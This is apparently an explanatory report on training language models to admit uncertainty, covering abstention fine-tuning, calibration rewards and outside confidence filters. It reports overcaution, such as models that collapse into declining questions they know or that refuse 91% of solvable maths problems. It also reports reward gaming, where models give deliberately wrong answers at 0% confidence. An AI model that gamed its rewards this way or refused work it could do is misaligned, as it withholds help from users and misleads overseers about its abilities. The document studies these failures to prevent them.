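Another approach is to drop borderline questions such as the antimony one. A lucky guess can make an unknown fact look known, and a badly worded reply can make a known fact look unknown, so examples near the cutoff may contradict each other. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, choose which examples to keep by looking inside the model. Their method, GeoDe, has three steps.

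First, the model answers 10,000 quiz questions, and the researchers train a probe on the results. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, in this case to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe defines a flat boundary in the space of activations, with likely right answers on one side and likely wrong ones on the other. Next, they measure how far every other training question lies from the boundary:

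$$d(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and offset. Finally, they keep the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary, label each one by the side it falls on, and fine-tune the model on them. The probe's AUROC fell below 0.6 near the boundary, so labels there would be close to random.

On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 with GeoDe and 75.0 with R-Tuning on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones. A much simpler filter, which kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten, scored 76.2, nearly half of that gain. GeoDe's method of looking inside the model therefore added 1.4 points over the filter. It also avoids sampling ten answers for every question, which may matter more in practice.

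An and colleagues also varied the mix of examples while holding the total at 20,000. With a larger share of "I don't know" targets, the model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They conclude that this kind of training can't remove needless refusals and false answers at the same time. The mix therefore acts as a second cutoff, which developers can set by accident if their questions are hard for the model.

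### Labels that no longer fit the model

The labels describe the model as it was when it answered the questions. Training then changes the model, and a company may later reuse the same examples on a newer one. The lower half of the Idk-SFT table gives the nearest measurement of how much this mismatch matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for Mistral 7B, truthful replies fell from 75% to 69%, and with labels made for Baichuan2 7B they fell to 62%. Part of this drop occurred because both borrowed sets contained more "I don't know" targets, which make a model decline more often in general. An updated version of the same model would also probably differ less from its predecessor than Llama does from Baichuan, so the drop would likely be smaller.

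Their remedy is to make new labels for each model. This requires ten answers to each of tens of thousands of questions, which is practical for a small model but tedious to repeat with every update. Changing the system around the model can also make labels obsolete. With document search, an assistant can answer questions it could not answer alone, so *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases its targets on what the model can answer with retrieved text.

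A different solution is to recompute the target throughout training. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a reject token to the model's vocabulary. Whenever the model's top prediction is not the correct next token, part of the target probability moves to the reject token:

$$\alpha = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

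If the model gives the correct token a probability of 20% and its top-ranked token 60%, $\alpha$ is about 0.33, so the target becomes 67% for the correct token and 33% for the reject token. As the model learns the fact, $\alpha$ shrinks to 0. A further penalty discourages the reject token wherever the model would have been right.

In its main use, the reject token's probability steers the model away from doubtful wording, and the token itself never appears in a reply. Llama 3 8B scored 33 for factual accuracy in biographies before fine-tuning, 25 after ordinary fine-tuning and 30 with this method, which therefore recovered over half of the loss. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested the same training objective on two sets of unfamiliar questions, accuracy was about 4 points lower than with knowledge-weighted training.

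### Its own limits or a type of question?

A model can fit these examples without relying on anything like its own knowledge. If most training questions about minor sports results are answered "I don't know", the model can reduce its loss by declining every question on that topic. The usual check is to test the model on questions from another source. Cheng and colleagues did this with real Google queries, and 70% of replies were truthful after training, compared with 61% from the instruction alone. But 75% of those queries were labelled "unknown", so a model that declined every one would have scored 75%. R-Tuning's results on unanswerable questions have a similar problem. Its 13-billion-parameter model declined at least 96% of them, far more than after ordinary fine-tuning, but these test sets contained no answerable questions, so they can't show whether the model declined selectively.

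Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They grade a model's answers as right or wrong, then train it to read a question with a proposed answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. They don't teach it to decline questions. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods they compared, such as asking the model for a percentage. A probe on the model's existing activations worked for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required changes to the model itself.

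Those changes can harm calibration if nothing limits them. Calibration error averaged 30% when the researchers trained without a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and 11% when they added one. The penalty barely changed AUROC, which rose from 0.70 to 0.72.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that a model could learn to estimate how reliable another model's answers were without access to that model's internals. Much of what the model learns must then be general, such as which questions are hard and which answers look wrong. An escalation system can use this knowledge because hard questions produce more errors, but it would miss errors peculiar to one model, such as an outdated rule about an otherwise easy subject. The method also produces a number, so a company can change the threshold for calling in a human without retraining the model.

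Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, argue that labels based on right and wrong answers tie the habit of admitting ignorance to particular facts. They instead train models on things that nobody could know. They invented technical terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", and kept 676 that did not appear in three search engines or a large collection of training text. Each question pairs an invented term with a real one. Three large models wrote the target replies, which explain the real term and say that the invented one is unknown. The dataset, HypoTermInstruct, has 11,151 questions.

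The experiment is unusually well controlled. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with and without earlier instruction training, using 100 settings for each. They ran every setting twice, once with ordinary examples and once with about 13% of them replaced by examples from HypoTermInstruct, for 800 runs in all.

On new questions about invented terms, the median gain was 25 to 26 points for Gemma and 0.2 to 1.2 points for Llama. Accuracy in written biographies of real people rose by less than 1 point for both. The habit spread beyond the training questions, but not far. This fits the mechanism Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default and keeps declining when a name is unfamiliar. Invented terms are unfamiliar too, whereas the mistakes about Andrej Karpathy's papers came from a familiar name.

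Side effects were small. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 0.3 points. Safety scores fell by about 2 points for the versions without earlier instruction training, but the authors expect later safety training to restore them. The models explicitly refused questions about real terms 0.1 to 1.8 points more often, but they also ignored the terms less often, so they gave more useful replies to valid questions overall.

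### When the answer must come from supplied text

At a support desk, the company's documents often matter more than what the model remembers. In the example of the second-hand coffee machine, the terms discuss the guarantee but not second owners. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) built 3,320 questions of this kind by pairing each question with text about a closely related one. A question about the theory of the photoelectric effect in 1905 might come with a passage about its discovery in 1887. They mixed these with 3,320 questions that the text did answer and told the model to write "Not Provided" when the text was insufficient.

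The US-Tuning method has two stages. In the first, the model sees a question and a passage and learns to reply only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". This made Llama 2 7B much better at spotting missing information but far too cautious.

| Llama 2 7B | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 58% |
| After the first stage | 52% | 84% |
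| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77% | 21% |
| First stage, then the US-Tuning second stage | 80% | 93% |

Ordinary training got the model answering questions again, but it also destroyed the new habit of admitting when information was missing. Every question in that training had an answer, so the instruction to write "Not Provided" never affected a reply, and the model learned to ignore it. The second stage of US-Tuning uses 300 similar questions but adds instructions that do affect the reply, such as a required tense or length. GPT-4 writes the target replies and revises each one until it follows every instruction. Training on these replies teaches the model to follow all its instructions, including the one about missing information.

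The gains varied between models, and some models got worse at answerable questions. Gemma 3 12B improved from 57% to 80% on unanswerable questions but fell from 94% to 85% on answerable ones. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, compared with a tenth at the hypothetical support desk, where the same rates would mean about 225 more correct admissions and 855 fewer right answers a month.

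## How can rewards teach a model to admit uncertainty?

Supervised fine-tuning requires developers to decide in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", and those fixed labels can go out of date. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a grader scores replies the model has just written.

### Three-way rewards

The simplest scheme turns the grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks into a training reward. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, a penalty the developers choose. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$, so answering pays only when

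$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

As with the benchmarks, the threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. The model gets the antimony question right 70% of the time, so answering it earns an average of 0.4 points with a penalty of 1, −0.2 with a penalty of 3 and −2 with a penalty of 9.

Most of the experiments below use a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading gives both the same score, so neither becomes more likely. With a three-way reward, the admission scores above the average and becomes more likely. If the group instead contains a right answer and an admission, the admission scores below the average and becomes less likely. The grader needs the right answers, but nobody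 has to label which questions the model can answer.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 to train two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on new CRAG questions when it could read retrieved documents, as a support assistant usually can.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| R-Tuning (example answers) | 48% | 33% | 19% |
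| Right-or-wrong reward | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 57% | 19% | 24% |

Compared with right-or-wrong grading, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by less than 4 percentage points. TruthRL's training also carried over to other kinds of question better than R-Tuning's did. On school maths problems, which neither method had trained on, the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91% of the questions, although the original model could solve 83% of them. The TruthRL model declined 3% and got 85% right.

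Wei and colleagues tried adding labels for questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse, and they suspect the labels stopped fitting the model as it learned.

### Choosing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues suggested stating the penalty in the instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether that is enough by itself. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions on school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and still got more than 10% wrong. In AbstentionBench, a prompt that described the situations in which models should abstain did make them abstain more often. Models of that generation may have found it easier to recognise a described situation than to compare their own chance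 of being right with a number.

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, and trained a separate model for each value. These are the results for Qwen3.5 4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | about 0% | 89% |
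| 1 | 88% | 6% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 96% |

The penalty of 1 is a clear improvement, since it removed nearly half of the wrong answers with almost no loss of right ones. With a penalty of 10, the model gave up about 26 points of right answers to avoid 9 points of wrong ones. This trade fits the reward, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%. If the model's underlying answers stayed the same, about 75% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

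In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining instead. If the reward for abstaining is $a$ and the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering has the higher expected reward when $2q - 1 > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

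| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right. Once the threshold rises above 47%, answering every question loses points, and a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by never answering. Qwen started at 68%, above all four thresholds, and its abstentions rose gradually.

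Rewards also work only if the model sometimes admits uncertainty during training. On open-ended maths problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, so there was almost never an admission to reward, and the trained model never abstained. To address this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions. After the reward training, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with the model that had reinforcement learning alone, its wrong answers fell from 34% to 26%, but its correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. Teaching the phrase at random thus seems to have replaced far more correct answers than wrong ones with abstentions.

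### Rewards for stated confidence

An assistant that states a number lets the operator choose the threshold later. To train one, developers need a reward that is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one, once its sign is reversed so that higher is better. If the model states confidence $s$ and its answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

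$$-q(1-s)^2 - (1-q)s^2 = -(s-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $s$, and that term is highest when $s = q$. For the antimony question, the model's average reward is −0.21 if it states 70%, −0.25 if it states 50%, and −0.30 if it states 100%.

The other term, $-q(1-q)$, creates a loophole. Even a perfectly honest model loses points for being unsure, and it loses nothing when $q$ is 0. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a right answer closes the loophole, because an honest model's expected reward becomes

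$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

which rises with the chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Brier reward alone | Brier reward plus 1 point if right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced this combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37. The model was right 63% of the time, so these figures are consistent with it stating nearly 100% confidence on every question, which would be useless for deciding when to escalate.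 RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.69 and a calibration error of 0.03, with 62% accuracy.

On HotpotQA, the probability the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but a calibration error of 0.36. RLCR's main advantage there was therefore better calibration. On six other question sets, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the answer probability.

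Damani and colleagues prove that this fix doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives $\ln s$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one, where $s$ is the model's stated confidence, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns more on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

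In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of cheating. Such a reward should meet three conditions. As stated confidence rises, a right answer should earn more and a wrong one less. Stating the true probability should be the best policy. An honest model's expected reward should rise with its chance of being right, $q$. The plain Brier reward breaks the third condition, and so does doubling the weight of the Brier term. With the doubled weight, an honest model's expected reward is $q(2q-1)$, which is below zero whenever $q$ is under 50%.

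They tested the theory by training three small models with different rewards. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with the Brier or logarithmic reward alone, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four question sets, including maths problems that it otherwise got right 95% of the time. With the safe rewards, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level under ordinary training.

Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models mostly leaned the way the theory predicts. A company that would rather escalate too often than too rarely could choose a reward that punishes overconfidence more. However, the most extreme reward of that kind cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

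### Why models can stop answering altogether

It made sense for the Granite model to abstain on every question, because it was wrong more often than the reward allowed. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying failure, in which a model stops answering even the questions it knows well.

Developers usually add an anchor to reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Let $g$ be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining, and let $v$ be the same quantity written as log-odds. In the simplest version of the analysis, training changes $v$ at the rate

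$$g(1-g)\,\big[(1+L)q - L - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering. The last part is the anchor, which pulls back towards the original value $v_0$ with strength $\beta$. The factor $g(1-g)$, which multiplies both, is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the reward and the anchor therefore both have less effect, and almost nothing moves it back towards answering.

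The same parameters serve all questions, so the pressure to stop answering hard ones also lowers $g$ for easy ones. If the model handled each question separately, a question it can answer well would keep pushing $g$ up. In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires that abstaining be a separate action, that questions share part of the mechanism that decides, and that answering everything lose points on average. The support assistant, which is right 80% of the time, would earn an average of 0.2 points per question with a penalty of 3 but lose 1 point with a penalty of 9, so only the higher penalty puts it at risk of collapse.

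If a model starts with a negative average reward and gradually stops answering, its average reward rises to 0. The developers might not notice at first that it has stopped answering, because the training curve looks like progress.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard quiz questions. They then tested it on 500 held-out questions that it knew well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way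 for about 6,000 more and then largely recovered, though the researchers did this run only once.

The usual form of GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer gets a value of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are rare, the algorithm therefore treats every penalty as 1 and encourages answers that have more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, it would encourage an answer with a 60% chance of being right, although the intended threshold is 82%.

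Earlier results mostly fit this account. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, at which the division does no harm, and its model with retrieved documents started close to break-even. In Reinforced Hesitation's experiments on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. A model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point but then recovered. Answering every puzzle would probably have lost points at that penalty too, so the condition makes collapse possible but not certain. The live experiments also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. It is still unclear whether the same thing happens when a model can reason first and then decline in its own words.

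Che and colleagues address this by no longer treating abstention as an action during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule, and software applies a threshold to the confidence afterwards. On the same mixture of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The method is close to RLCR, but it gives correctness more weight and reads confidence from the model's internal activations instead of its words.

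### A confidence target set at run time

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into the model, but a company would prefer to ask the same assistant for 90% reliability on guarantee claims and 60% on recipe questions. Reinforced Hesitation tried training a single model to read the penalty from its prompt, with little success. The model's abstention rate moved by 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

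*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier method of this kind failed. Most groups of replies contained only one or two different scores. When there were two, GRPO's division by the spread of the scores erased the size of the penalty, as in the example of the eight replies. The training signal was then the same whether the prompt asked for 90% confidence or 10%.

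Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This brings back the size of the penalty, which for a target $t$ is $t/(1-t)$, and so creates a new difficulty. The penalty is 1 for a 50% target but 99 for a 99% target, and a few demanding examples can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a given target by $(1-t)^b$. With $b = 1$, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected reward of

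$$q(1-t) - (1-q)\,t = q - t$$

so answering still pays exactly when $q$ is above the target. They raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, because the larger penalties help the model learn to tell targets apart early on and the smaller ones keep the later stages stable.

On eight benchmarks, raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points below the 90% target. The shortfall depended heavily on the type of question. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 1 point on HotpotQA, which was part of the training data, and 37 points on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. A company would need to check the model's accuracy on the company's own questions before relying on the target.

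He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using an outside rule that withheld RLCR's answer when its stated confidence was below the target. On a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model and RLEC did better with the larger one. RLCR stated confidence only in steps of 10 points, so an operator could not set a threshold between, say, 70% and 80%. RLEC's abstention rate changed fairly smoothly on competition maths when the researchers raised the target one point at a time.

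### Can a model learn to abstain to avoid hard work?

If a model isn't penalized for saying "I don't know", it might say so on problems that it could solve with more effort. A three-way reward only partly prevents this. More effort raises the chance of a right answer, but if the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, raising that chance from 40% to 80% doesn't increase the reward, because abstaining is still the better choice. The reward then gives the model little incentive to improve on such problems.

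Some training setups also penalize replies that run too long. In Reinforced Hesitation's puzzle experiments, the penalty for exceeding 4,096 tokens was half the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost the model 10 points, an overlong reply lost it 5, and giving up lost it none.

The same experiments show that many abstentions were avoidable. The model with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in total, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. About three quarters of the abstentions became right answers. The model wasn't necessarily saving effort when it abstained, since its first line of reasoning may really have failed. But "I don't know" from such a model may mean only that one attempt failed, so asking once or twice more before calling a person could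 be worthwhile.

Tan and colleagues' comparison has clearer evidence of giving up. They removed some of the source text from HotpotQA questions, and the table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on those questions.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers and double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
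| Right answers and logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |

When the chance of success is low, the rewards in the last two rows favour deliberate failure over an honest attempt. Accuracy fell most steeply on the harder questions, and by the end of training the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This looks like an honest admission, so accuracy split by difficulty is more informative than the wording of the replies. The second row shows that developers can avoid the problem by choosing a safe reward.

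Another useful check is to force the model to answer, which He and colleagues did by setting the target to 0%. RLEC's smaller model then got 57.4% of the questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, so it had kept nearly all of its ability. In Che and colleagues' collapsed model, the forced answers revealed knowledge that the model no longer used, but the control run showed that the model abstained because of pressure from other questions. These experiments show that badly designed rewards can teach a model to give up, but none of them shows a model abstaining to save effort on a problem it expects to solve.

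### Filtering answers from outside the model

A developer could also leave abstention out of training altogether. The model always answers, and separate software estimates how likely the answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is too low. Several estimators are in common use:

- Token probabilities. The software averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. This costs almost nothing but is often the weakest signal.
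- Self-evaluation. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of "True".
- Sampled agreement. The model answers several times, and the software groups the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely they spread over the groups, using the same entropy formula as R-Tuning's second version. It requires several runs for each question.
- Probes. A probe on the model's internal activations, as in GeoDe, needs a set of graded answers to learn from but adds little cost afterwards.

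Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that this approach works at least as well as teaching a model to abstain. They begin by asking where the benefit of abstention training comes from. Let $r_0$ be the error rate before any abstention and $c$ the coverage. The risk after training is then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

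$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much training improved the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures how well the model chooses when to withhold an answer. It is the share of the questions it declines that the original model would have got wrong.

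At the support desk, the original error rate is 20% and the coverage is 80%, so the first term is 25%. If 1,600 of the 2,000 withheld answers would have been wrong, $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 80%, which lowers the risk by 20 percentage points to the 5% in the earlier example. If training also corrects 200 more answers than it makes wrong, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 2.5% and the risk falls to 2.5%. This would halve the number of errors, but the assistant would be no better at choosing when to abstain.

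Zhang and colleagues found something similar in TruthRL. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without document search. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model would have got 84% wrong. The figure was only 59% for a filter based on the original model's token probabilities, but 85% for one based on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage over a good filter came from better answers.

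The paper's own method, TAPS, first trains the model with an ordinary reward for right answers and then applies an external filter to its answers. The table compares the average risk of TAPS, with a probe as the filter, to that of three methods that train the model to abstain, all at the same coverage.

| Abstention training | Its risk | TAPS risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4% | 26.0% | 1.5 |
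| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% | 8.1 |
| UCPO (a newer reinforcement-learning method) | 32.0% | 22.6% | 9.4 |

The result is convincing against R-Tuning and UCPO, because filtering the original model without further training beat both on average. The lead over TruthRL is less secure. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse on average.

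TAPS is much easier to adjust than TruthRL because an operator can change its threshold at any time, while each TruthRL model has a fixed level of caution. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues had reported a stronger effect on CRAG, where the share of declined questions rose from 15% to 34% as the abstention reward rose from −0.5 to 0.5. The reward's effect may therefore depend on the questions.

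Together with the collapse analysis, these results weaken the case for training a model to choose between an answer and "I don't know". They are less of a problem for stated confidence, because a threshold can be applied to it outside the model. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were right. On HotpotQA the two had similar AUROCs, 0.69 and 0.66. On questions from other sources, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58 while RLCR's stayed at 0.68. A company whose customers keep asking new kinds of questions might therefore do better with the model's stated confidence than with a classifier trained on older questions.

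Rewards can also teach a model to match its stated confidence to an outside estimate. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers to each question and group them by meaning. The model earns a point for writing "sure" if at least half of the answers agree with the one it gave, or "unsure" if fewer do. It earns a separate reward for being right, because otherwise it could learn to repeat one wrong answer and call it "sure". On quiz questions from a source not used in training, Llama 3 8B scored 71 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining when trained this way, compared with 50 when trained with R-Tuning. R-Tuning did better on questions like those in the training set, 79 to 74. After training, the model can signal its confidence in one run per question, while measuring agreement between samples would take ten.

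Zhang and colleagues tested only questions with known answers and left document search and agents to future work. A filter that estimates whether an answer is right cannot detect that a refund needs a manager's approval. It could hold back "Yes, the guarantee covers the pump", but a staff member would then receive only a low score and have to work out the problem from the beginning. If the assistant writes that the terms don't mention second owners, the staff member knows what to look up. Some newer reward schemes give the model credit for naming what is missing in this way.

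## What form should the admission take so that software can read it?

An admission may have to serve the software that decides whether to escalate, the customer who asked the question and the staff member who takes over. Wording that suits one may not suit the others.

In the coffee machine example, the assistant could use six forms to admit that the terms don't mention second owners:

| Form | What the assistant writes |
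|---|---|
| Free wording | "The guarantee lasts two years, but I'm not sure it carries over to a new owner." |
| Fixed phrase | "I don't know." (always in exactly these words) |
| Number | "Yes, the guarantee covers the pump. Confidence: 55%" |
| Special marker | "The guarantee lasts two years. She is the second owner", followed by the word "uncertain" in angle brackets |
| Field in structured output | `status: needs_human; missing: rule on second owners` |
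| Tool call | `transfer_to_human(reason: "terms don't cover second owners")` |

Each form needs different software to read it and arrives at a different point in the response.

| Form | How software reads it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Free wording | Interprets the sentence, for example with an LLM judge | Anywhere in the reply |
| Fixed phrase | Searches for the exact text | Usually in place of an answer |
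| Number | Extracts it and compares it with a threshold | Usually after the answer |
| Special marker | Searches for the marker | Possibly during the reasoning, before any answer |
| Field in structured output | Looks up the field by name | Usually once the whole output is complete |
| Tool call | Carries out the requested action | As a separate step, before or instead of a reply |

The timing of the admission matters most in products that show a reply while the model is still writing it. A customer may read "Yes, the guarantee covers the pump" and close the window before "Confidence: 55%" appears. The company can hold each reply until it is complete, but then every customer waits a little longer.

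### Phrases and numbers

An admission in ordinary words needs no agreed format, and customers can understand it. But *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) points out that expressions of doubt give only a coarse measure of confidence. One reply may contain several overlapping expressions, and their meaning varies between subjects and cultures. It isn't obvious whether "probably" belongs above or below a 70% threshold.

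A fixed phrase makes the admission much easier for software to detect. Idk-SFT trained a model to use one such phrase, which a program can find with an exact search. The search fails if the assistant writes "I do not know" or replies in Spanish. A looser search raises false alarms on sentences such as "If you don't know the model number, look under the base." The phrase also doesn't show whether the assistant lacks a fact, a product name or the authority to grant a refund.

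Fixed text can also appear at the wrong moment. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), an environment for testing AI agents, simulated customers print one fixed string when they have finished and another when the agent transfers them. Under the guidelines, they should not print the first string just after consenting to an action, because that ends the conversation before the agent can carry it out. Searching for the exact string can't catch this mistake, because the text is correct.

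If the assistant gives its confidence as a number, the company can adjust the threshold for calling in a human, but the number is ambiguous when the assistant has no answer. Suppose it writes "The terms don't cover this. Confidence: 95%". The 95% is its confidence that the terms don't cover the question, but a rule that escalates everything below 70% won't send the case to staff. A number also can't show that a case needs a manager's authority.

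### Fields and tool calls

For structured output, developers give the model a template with named fields. Some systems can force the output to fit the template by blocking any token that would break it. This ensures that the fields are present, but their values can still be wrong. For example, the assistant might set the status to "answered" and then explain in the answer field that it couldn't find the rule.

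The order of the fields can matter too, because the model writes them one at a time. If the status comes before the answer, the model has to predict whether it will succeed. If the status comes after, the model can take the finished answer into account, but it may also be biased towards what it has just written.

A tool call is a request for software to do something, such as look up an order. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, includes a tool that transfers the customer to a human. Under its policy for a telephone company, the agent must call the tool first and then send a fixed message asking the customer to hold. The call itself starts the transfer, so software doesn't need to interpret any wording. The policy doesn't allow a call and a message in the same step, so a proper handoff takes two steps. If the agent sends only the message, the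 customer isn't transferred.

The transfer call also has a narrower meaning than an admission. The policy allows it only when the agent's permitted actions can't deal with the request, and the retail policy in *TRACER* (2026) has the same rule. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) includes instructions for τ³-bench, a later test in the same series, that explicitly tell the agent not to transfer merely because "an answer is uncertain". An agent that follows this rule could have serious doubts about the guarantee and never call the tool. A company that wants doubt to trigger a transfer has to write that into its own instructions.

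An assistant can use separate tools for cases that need different people. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has one tool for transferring customers and others for asking them questions, and its instructions forbid questions in ordinary text. Software can then tell a missing booking number, which the customer can supply, from a request that needs staff.

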